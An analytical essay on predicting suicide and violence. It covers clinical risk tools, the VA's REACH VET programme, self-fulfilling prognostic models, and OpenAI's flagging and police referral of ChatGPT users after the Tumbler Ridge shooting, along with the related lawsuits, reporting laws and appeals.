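Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics have attacked the wrong kind of tool. Older scales put people into categories, but some newer tools can give each person a probability. Fazel helped to develop one of these, OxSATS, which uses 11 facts about a person who has come to hospital after self-harm to estimate their chance of dying by suicide within a year. It had an AUC of 0.77 when the developers tested it on new patients, and its probabilities were reasonably accurate. A probability lets the doctor and patient choose their own threshold, which might be higher for hospital admission if the patient has a supportive family.

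But a clinic with ten therapy places still needs a cutoff, so Seyedsalehi and Fazel's second argument is more important. They think that whether a PPV is too low depends on what happens to flagged patients. They cite an economic study of American primary care that found a safety plan and follow-up phone calls could be worth the money even if only 0.8 percent of flagged patients would attempt suicide. For therapy, which costs more, the figure was 1.7 percent. Most of the flags can be wrong without much loss if the response does no harm and helps in other ways too.

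Nielssen and colleagues object that if a treatment is both effective and harmless, a hospital cannot justify refusing it to low-risk patients, who are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. If the treatment is not harmless, the hospital cannot justify imposing it on so many people to help a few. The researchers would give every psychiatric patient a good standard of care, with safer wards and support in the weeks after discharge. This is a strong argument for basic care, but a weaker one for extra services that no hospital could afford to give everyone. The American health service for veterans provides a test of that case.

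### REACH VET

The Veterans Health Administration began using a model of suicide risk called REACH VET nationwide in 2017. Every month, software calculates a risk score for everyone who has received care there in the past two years, using information such as diagnoses, medication, hospital visits and earlier suicide attempts. It flags the patients with the highest 0.1 percent of scores at each of 141 centres, a little over 6,000 people in all. A coordinator at the centre passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review their treatment and contact them to offer more support. This can include a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs and people to call. By the end of 2018, staff were trying to contact 86 percent of the people flagged and reaching about 61 percent.

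Most of these flags are wrong. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.3 million patients died by suicide, and only three or four of them, about 2 percent, were among the 6,276 flagged. The PPV was therefore 0.054 percent, or about one in 1,850. The low PPV is partly unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster who flagged 6,276 people could be right about only 179 of them. The flags predicted attempts much better. About 5 percent of the flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days, roughly 170 times the rate among everyone else.

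People get flagged when they are doing especially badly, partly because a recent attempt raises the score, and many would improve anyway, so comparing patients before and after a flag could not by itself show whether the programme helped. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore combined three comparisons. They measured how each person changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it, and compared this with the change among people who had just missed the cutoff. They then repeated this comparison for patients from 2014 and 2015 whom the model would have flagged if the programme had existed.

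The share of people with a recorded suicide attempt illustrates the method. With the programme, it fell by 10 percentage points among flagged patients and 4 points among those just below the cutoff, a difference of 6 points. In the earlier period, without the programme, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 2 points for the programme. Looking only at the flagged patients would have suggested an effect of 10 points.

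After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues put the reduction at 5 points. The adjustment more than doubled the effect, which is odd because the groups were similar in age and nearly all male, so the unadjusted figure may be safer. For every 100 people flagged, the programme was also associated with about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions, 3 fewer days with an emergency visit and 31 more completed appointments over six months. These benefits are modest but worthwhile, although the groups' trends had differed slightly before the programme began.

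*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years and found no significant change in deaths from suicide or any other cause. At two years the estimated suicide rate was 8 percent lower with the programme, but the margin of error ran from 32 percent lower to 24 percent higher. The study would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference within a year. So nobody knows whether REACH VET saves lives, and it could hardly have a large effect on total deaths, because 98 percent of them are among people it never flags.

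Still, a low PPV can be tolerable in REACH VET because a veteran flagged by mistake gets a phone call and a review of treatment, and can decline any extra help. If doctors used Pokorny's flags to detain people in hospital, they would have to confine about 27 men for as long as five years to protect one. That would also give patients a reason to hide suicidal thoughts. NHS England notes that fear of being admitted already stops many people from talking about them.

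People even complain about not being flagged. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) quotes Paulette Yazzie, an air force veteran who found it offensive that the health service could justify overlooking women at risk. Unlike Robert McDaniel, who wanted to get off the Chicago police's list, Yazzie wanted more women flagged, because this flag brings help. A new version of the model, released in 2025, counts military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors, and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

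### Forecasts that cause the death they predict

A flag that ends treatment is far more dangerous, because acting on it can cause the death it predicts. Suppose a model labels 100 patients as hopeless, and 20 of them would have lived with treatment. If doctors stop treating all 100, all 100 die, and the hospital's records show 100 correct predictions even though 20 were false positives. Detention also hides false positives, but it does so by preventing the predicted harm, so nobody can tell which detainees would have been harmless if released.

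Doctors face this problem after cardiac arrest. Many patients remain in a coma after their heart restarts, and doctors must judge whether the brain will recover. If recovery seems hopeless, doctors and relatives often agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours, because sedatives and cooling treatment can make the brain look more damaged than it is.

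In 2016, Jonathan Elmer and colleagues studied patients in North American hospitals whose doctors had withdrawn life support within 72 hours because they expected a poor neurological outcome. These patients made up about a third of those who died in hospital. Elmer's team compared them with similar patients whose treatment continued, and estimated that 26 percent would have survived with continued treatment and 16 percent would have recovered well enough to function. The true figures may be lower, since doctors probably saw signs of severe brain damage that the data did not include. At least some of the forecasts were probably wrong, but because the patients died after life support was withdrawn, no one can tell which.

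*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that the usual checks on a model can miss this kind of harm. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with terminal cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will live for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

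Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that with radiotherapy 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group live for six months. The model's AUC is 0.60. If the fast group no longer gets radiotherapy, only 20 of them live that long. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more people have died early.

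The proof covers hospitals that used to treat everyone and now treat only the patients with the better forecast. If the treatment helps both groups, the AUC stays the same or rises, because the patients who lose treatment were already expected to do worse. This is true however good or bad the model was at the start. The proof is limited to a simple model that divides patients into two groups by a single fact, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated cases to later work.

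Calibration gives a better warning, because the model predicted that 40 percent of the fast group would live for six months and 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model changes who gets treatment and its probabilities are still correct afterwards, the change did not affect anyone's outcome. But an analyst who saw the mismatch might assume that the model was out of date and lower its forecast to 20 percent. The probabilities would then be right again, but the patients would still be going without treatment. Someone who checked only the later records of the 100 "hopeless" patients would find nothing wrong, since a forecast of certain death would match them.

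The same reasoning works in reverse for suicide flags. If outreach to high-risk patients prevents deaths, the model that flagged them looks less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might scrap an effective programme because its success had lowered that score. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that REACH VET may have prevented some of the attempts its model predicted, though they think the effect on their figures was small.

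Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI mainly by checking whether its predictions remain accurate. The researchers would prefer that regulators track what happens to patients. They think the best test is to give a model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also want trials of this kind, but as of 2024 they knew of none for any suicide prediction model.

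## AI companies that flag users as threats: ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A veteran flagged by REACH VET gets a call from a clinician, whereas a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI flags as a danger to others may get a visit from the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already had a procedure for referring users to the police in 2025, but few people outside the company paid attention to it until a case in which OpenAI decided not to contact them.

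On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and took her own life. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) attributes this account to police. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

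Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had also used a second account.

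OpenAI's automated system flagged the right person, and the false negative came afterwards, when people decided not to refer the case to the police. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting them.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria, which it had begun revising "several months" earlier. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the attack, OpenAI evidently did not apply them to this account, which it had already banned.

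It is much harder to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. In June 2025, police would have received a teenager's conversations about gun violence, eight months before she acted on anything. They might have found weapons or persuaded her to get help, or they might have visited once and closed the file.

### What the lawsuits allege

Survivors and bereaved families have sued OpenAI in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. Teachers, students and a principal who filed on 2 September accuse the company of knowing an attack was coming and making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further claim, which OpenAI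 denies, that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked a recommendation to call the police.

British Columbia sued on 21 September. It wants damages for costs such as mental health care and a replacement school, and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

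OpenAI says its reviewers applied a threshold that turned out to be too strict. The plaintiffs say the people closest to the evidence made the right forecast, but executives rejected it. No court has decided which account is correct. If the plaintiffs are right, Tumbler Ridge is weak evidence about whether anyone can predict an attack from a chat log and stronger evidence about who should have the final say on flagged users.

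OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It mainly argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The company says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90 percent after updates in autumn 2025 that she disliked. These figures may help OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they help less against the charge that the company failed to warn anyone, because so many refusals also gave it many chances to notice her.

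OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge part of this. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats quoted in the court filings secret, apart from weapons instructions and references to third parties. Whether the complete logs will be made public is still in dispute. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, outsiders will read the chats knowing that a shooting followed.

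### From an automated flag to a police referral

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* in April 2026. Software first scans what users write and do, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and comparisons with known files. Trained staff then look at each flagged conversation, the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on.

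Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI's process resembles structured professional judgement, with automated screening as a first step. Software narrows hundreds of millions of users to a number that people can review, and those people make the final decision, guided by set criteria. But OpenAI has described its criteria only in general terms, whereas the HCR-20's twenty items are public, so independent researchers could test whether two assessors agreed and whether the people they rated as high-risk became violent.

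The one known change is that a user no longer has to discuss all of the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. The new rule would cover someone like Van Rootselaar, whose account the company decided in 2025 did not meet its threshold for referral. It will also catch more people who have no plan, as the looser cutoffs did in Rosen's suicide example. O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. The pressure so far has been toward more referrals, because ministers summon a company when it fails to report a killer but never hear about the harmless users it refers.

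### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. The first full report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures.

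OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* gives ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users, so only about one in 4.5 million of them was referred to the authorities that quarter. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI made more referrals in three months than it received requests of either kind in six months.

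The post said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to talk through murdering his eight-year-old son and assaulting the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

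The arrest may have saved a child's life. But it is a poor example for the third quarter, because a man who had spent 54 days in custody by 13 August must have been arrested in June. It also shows how hard it will be to measure success, since an arrest, like detention, can prevent anyone from learning that a forecast was wrong. A future report could count arrests, but an arrest means only that the police shared OpenAI's concern. The number of referrals the police investigated and closed as unfounded would be more informative.

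In the October post, OpenAI also announced milder responses. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) adds that parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. Ending a chat by mistake does the user very little harm, so OpenAI can reasonably do it on much weaker evidence than it would need to call the police. But people who lose access can regain it or go elsewhere. Van Rootselaar used a second account and, according to OpenAI, said she would switch to another company's AI.

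### An invented example with 500 million users

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its flags are right. The following example uses invented numbers and gives the system a far higher accuracy than any instrument described so far.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. Its automated system catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000. It therefore flags 45 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged users is planning an attack, even though the system's likelihood ratio is 9,000, compared with 2 to 6 for the tools that courts use.

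Suppose human reviewers now read all the flagged conversations. They pass on 90 percent of the true flags and 0.9 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. They refer about 40 planners and 450 harmless people to the police, so about one referral in twelve is correct. About ten of the 50 planners are not referred.

The review removes almost all of the false flags in this example, but its accuracy is the least certain assumption. The psychiatrists and nurses in Lidz's emergency room study had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, while the example assumes 100 for the reviewers. Reading a person's stated plans is easier than guessing what a patient will do in six months, so 100 may not be absurd. But the reviewers see the same words as the software, and a realistic short story that the software wrongly flagged could mislead them too. If they passed on 9 percent of the false flags instead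 of 0.9 percent, the police would receive about 4,500 harmless people along with the same 40 planners.

The result depends just as much on what counts as the harm. Mass attacks are extremely rare, while violence and threats within families and between former partners are much more common. OpenAI's own two examples were a father accused of threatening his son and a case of cyberstalking. The next table keeps the software and reviewers the same and changes only the number of users planning something the company would want to report.

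| Users planning serious harm | True referrals | False referrals | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 450 | 8 percent |
| 500 | 405 | 450 | 47 percent |
| 5,000 | 4,050 | 450 | 90 percent |

OpenAI's total of 200 referrals therefore does not show whether most of them were right. Even if most were, the company could be usually right about violent partners and still often be wrong about teenagers who write about school shootings.

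Some people would accept the first row's eleven pointless police visits for each planned attack, because forty attacks could kill many people. Few people object to Mossman's metal detector, which has a far worse record. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the police do when they arrive. The people who visited Robert McDaniel in Chicago offered him help, but he believes the visit got him shot.

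### Threat assessment and the Tarasoff ruling

The instruments in the earlier cases mostly classified people by the groups they belonged to. Defenders of flagging can say that OpenAI's approach differs because it responds to what a person has said about an attack.

This is the principle of threat assessment, a method that the US Secret Service developed in the 1990s. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked or tried to attack prominent figures in the United States, and found no useful profile of an assassin. The attackers resembled each other mostly in their behaviour. They had chosen targets, looked for weapons and made plans. An investigator should therefore ask whether a person is moving towards an attack, rather than whether he seems like the sort of person who would carry one out. Fein and Vossekuil also distinguished making a threat from posing one, since many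 threats are empty and many attackers never threaten their target.

The Secret Service and the US Department of Education later studied 37 school attacks that took place between 1974 and 2000. In about four out of five, someone else knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. Usually this was a friend or classmate, and adults seldom heard about it. Only about one attacker in six had threatened the target directly. A teenager who once confided in a friend may now confide in a chatbot, and the company that runs it can report what it learns, which friends usually didn't do.

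These findings also support OpenAI's decision to stop requiring an explicit target, means and time. A reviewer who waited for all three would miss attackers who reveal their plans in pieces. But when those details are missing, the reviewer has less evidence of planning and has to rely more on an impression of the person, which threat assessment was supposed to avoid.

The Secret Service studied people who had already attacked, so its research can show how many attackers revealed their intentions beforehand, but not how many people who say such things go on to attack. Meehl and Rosen warned psychologists against confusing the two. Studies that start from threats have less alarming results. When the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested a threat assessment procedure in 35 Virginia schools, staff handled 188 threats and quickly resolved 70 percent of them as jokes, outbursts or figures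 of speech. The schools knew of no threat that a student carried out. Staff could ask the students what they had meant and talk to their friends and parents, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the conversation to go on.

The law has a well-known precedent for acting on stated intent. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar stopped going to therapy and killed her two months later.

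In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim. This might mean warning the victim or the police. Psychiatrists objected that they could not predict violence reliably. The court accepted that prediction was difficult but answered that the therapists in this case had predicted correctly, so it could impose a duty without settling how often such predictions are wrong. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient makes a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

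OpenAI's lawyers are right that the ruling does not automatically apply to a chatbot. The duty arose from the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask more questions. It is also unclear whether the account would have met the later limit in June 2025. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the account contained violent scenarios but no credible and imminent plan. The plaintiffs could answer that a company that reads users' messages, assesses them against risk criteria and consults mental health experts has taken on much of a therapist's role.

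Poddar's case also shows that a referral may not be enough. His therapist called the police, but the call ended his treatment without protecting Tarasoff.

### Fiction, venting and mental illness

ChatGPT conversations contain a great deal of violent planning and stated intent that no one means to act on. A novelist working on a thriller may spend weeks on a killer's choice of weapon and escape route. The story can include a target, means and time, which, under a strict checklist, would be the most serious evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical and political ways, and gives this as a reason for human review. Context will often help reviewers, since most novelists mention that they are writing a novel. But someone planning an attack can say the same, and a reviewer who has learned this will be less inclined to believe the novelist.

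Venting is harder to assess. "I'm going to kill my boss" is nearly always a complaint, and people say such things to a chatbot partly because a colleague might take offence or repeat them. A friend knows the speaker's temper and sense of humour, but a reviewer at OpenAI may have only a few weeks of messages from a stranger, perhaps in translation.

Mental illness is probably the most serious problem. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have unwanted thoughts about harming someone they love. A new mother may describe, in detail and with horror, an image of stabbing her baby. The conversation has a named victim and a weapon, but the thought distresses her because it is the opposite of what she wants. A man with psychosis may say he has to stop his neighbours before they poison him. He could be dangerous, or frightened and unlikely to leave his flat. Both people need a doctor far more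 than an armed officer.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, as reported in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At the same rate, the invented company with 500 million users would have 750,000 such people in a week. To stay within the limit of 50,000 wrongly flagged people among all its users, the software would have to avoid flagging nearly everyone who is suicidal, including those who are also angry at somebody.

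The threat of being reported may also stop people from talking. Psychiatrists raised this objection to the duty in *Tarasoff*, and NHS England found that fear of hospital admission keeps many patients from mentioning suicidal thoughts. A young man who knows that ChatGPT may report him could take his violent thoughts to a therapist, which would be better. He could also keep them to himself or use an unmonitored model on his own computer. The company would then lose sight of harmless and dangerous users alike, and the dangerous ones have more reason to leave.

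### False alarms from school monitoring software

American schools have used similar monitoring on a smaller scale for years. Gaggle, one of several companies that provide it, scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence, self-harm and bullying. It sends alerts to school staff and sometimes to the police.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. She replied in a chat on a school account, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

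The message contains a target group, an intention and a day of the week, but in the context of the whole chat it is a stupid joke by an embarrassed child. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a teachable moment. But a 2023 Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law rules out the second step in OpenAI's procedure, in which someone reads the surrounding messages and can dismiss the flag.

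The reporters also obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and over 200 were false alarms about homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity.

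School officials counted an alert as correct if it raised any real concern, including that a student seemed unhappy, so the PPV of about one in three is not directly comparable to the much lower figure in the invented example. Nobody has shown that a third of these students would have hurt themselves or anyone else. A closer comparison is the 53 percent that Monahan mentions for an attempt at prediction that counted disturbing the peace as a success.

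Wrong alerts in Lawrence mostly wasted people's time and invaded students' privacy. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to send students for mental health examinations against their will in 72 cases. Some of those students were probably in danger, and some parents and school officials credit the software with saving lives. But a forced examination is frightening, and other students learn that writing about their feelings can lead to one.

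The lesson does not carry over completely, because ChatGPT's users are mostly adults outside any school. OpenAI also makes a few hundred referrals, while Gaggle sends alerts in bulk, which suggests that OpenAI's filter is much stricter. The Tennessee case is still relevant because it shows that the quality of the software matters little once the people who receive an alert believe they must act on it.

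### Laws on reporting users

American federal law does not generally require a chatbot company to report a user who might become violent. The Stored Communications Act allows but does not require certain providers to give the authorities a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT. Companies therefore set their own thresholds. In 2025, the privacy policy of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, allowed the company to disclose personal data where it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. That is a broader ground than imminent and credible risk.

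American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. This rule works fairly well because an image of abuse is itself evidence of a crime, so a reviewer does not have to predict anything. A conversation about a possible shooting is usually legal, and it matters only because of what the user might do later.

The European Union goes further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime, including a likely future one, that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. But the rule was written mainly for social media and file storage, and it is unclear whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot. The act also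 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users, so a company that doesn't monitor conversations may have nothing to report.

Since the shooting, Canada has drafted Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would set up a commission that issues guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. When users express an intention to harm themselves or others, chatbot companies would have to direct them to crisis services. Chatbot companies would also have to tell the commission what criteria, if any, they use to decide when to notify police.

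The words "if any" mean that the bill does not require referrals. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill would still expose users to police review, and objects that nothing defines which crisis service is appropriate. The worry about police review is reasonable because, after Tumbler Ridge, a company would be reluctant to tell a Canadian regulator that it has no referral criteria, or to keep strict ones.

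In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against a low threshold for reporting users to police, because the same logic would apply to email, text messages and documents stored online, and so to nearly everything people write. He would require companies to publish their reporting standards and the number of people they report each year. He accepts that, in hindsight, it would have been better to report Van Rootselaar, but he thinks a company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

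His proposal is sensible but incomplete, and OpenAI's promised reports could meet part of it. A yearly total of referrals would not be enough. In the invented example, 8 percent of the 490 referrals are correct under one assumption about users, and readers could not tell that from the total. The published figures would also have to include what the police found.

### Records and appeals after a referral

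OpenAI says that people can appeal its enforcement decisions and that it reviews those appeals. This covers bans, which users notice at once. But the April post describes no way to appeal a referral to the police, and a user may first learn of one when the police arrive. If OpenAI later decided it had been wrong and restored the account, the police would still have the report.

How long police keep such information, and who can see it, varies from place to place. A Canadian case suggests what can go wrong. In November 2013 an American border officer at Toronto's airport turned away Ellen Richardson, who had committed no crime and was on her way to a cruise, citing her hospital stay for depression the year before. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Ann Cavoukian, investigated and reported in 2014 that Toronto police routinely entered the suicide attempts they attended into a national police database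 that American officers could search. A call for help could therefore give border officers in another country a record of a person's suicide attempt.

A referral from an AI company could be passed on in the same way. The Brazilian case went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to a ministry in Brasília and finally to the local police. Each office may keep its own copy. An officer who looks the person up five years later might find only that an American technology company once considered him an imminent threat, with no note that the police found nothing. England's indefinite sentences showed how long officials can rely on an earlier judgement that nobody has checked, although a confidential police record is far less damaging than prison.

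To correct the record, the person would need to show what the conversation was about, and a user whose account OpenAI has closed would have to ask OpenAI for that evidence. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the company gave investigators only what his client had typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that the two were writing a story together, that the chatbot had introduced the violent idea, or that the man had rejected it. They might also show that he meant what he typed. Even the government of British Columbia, which is investigating a mass murder, has had trouble getting the full conversations. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.
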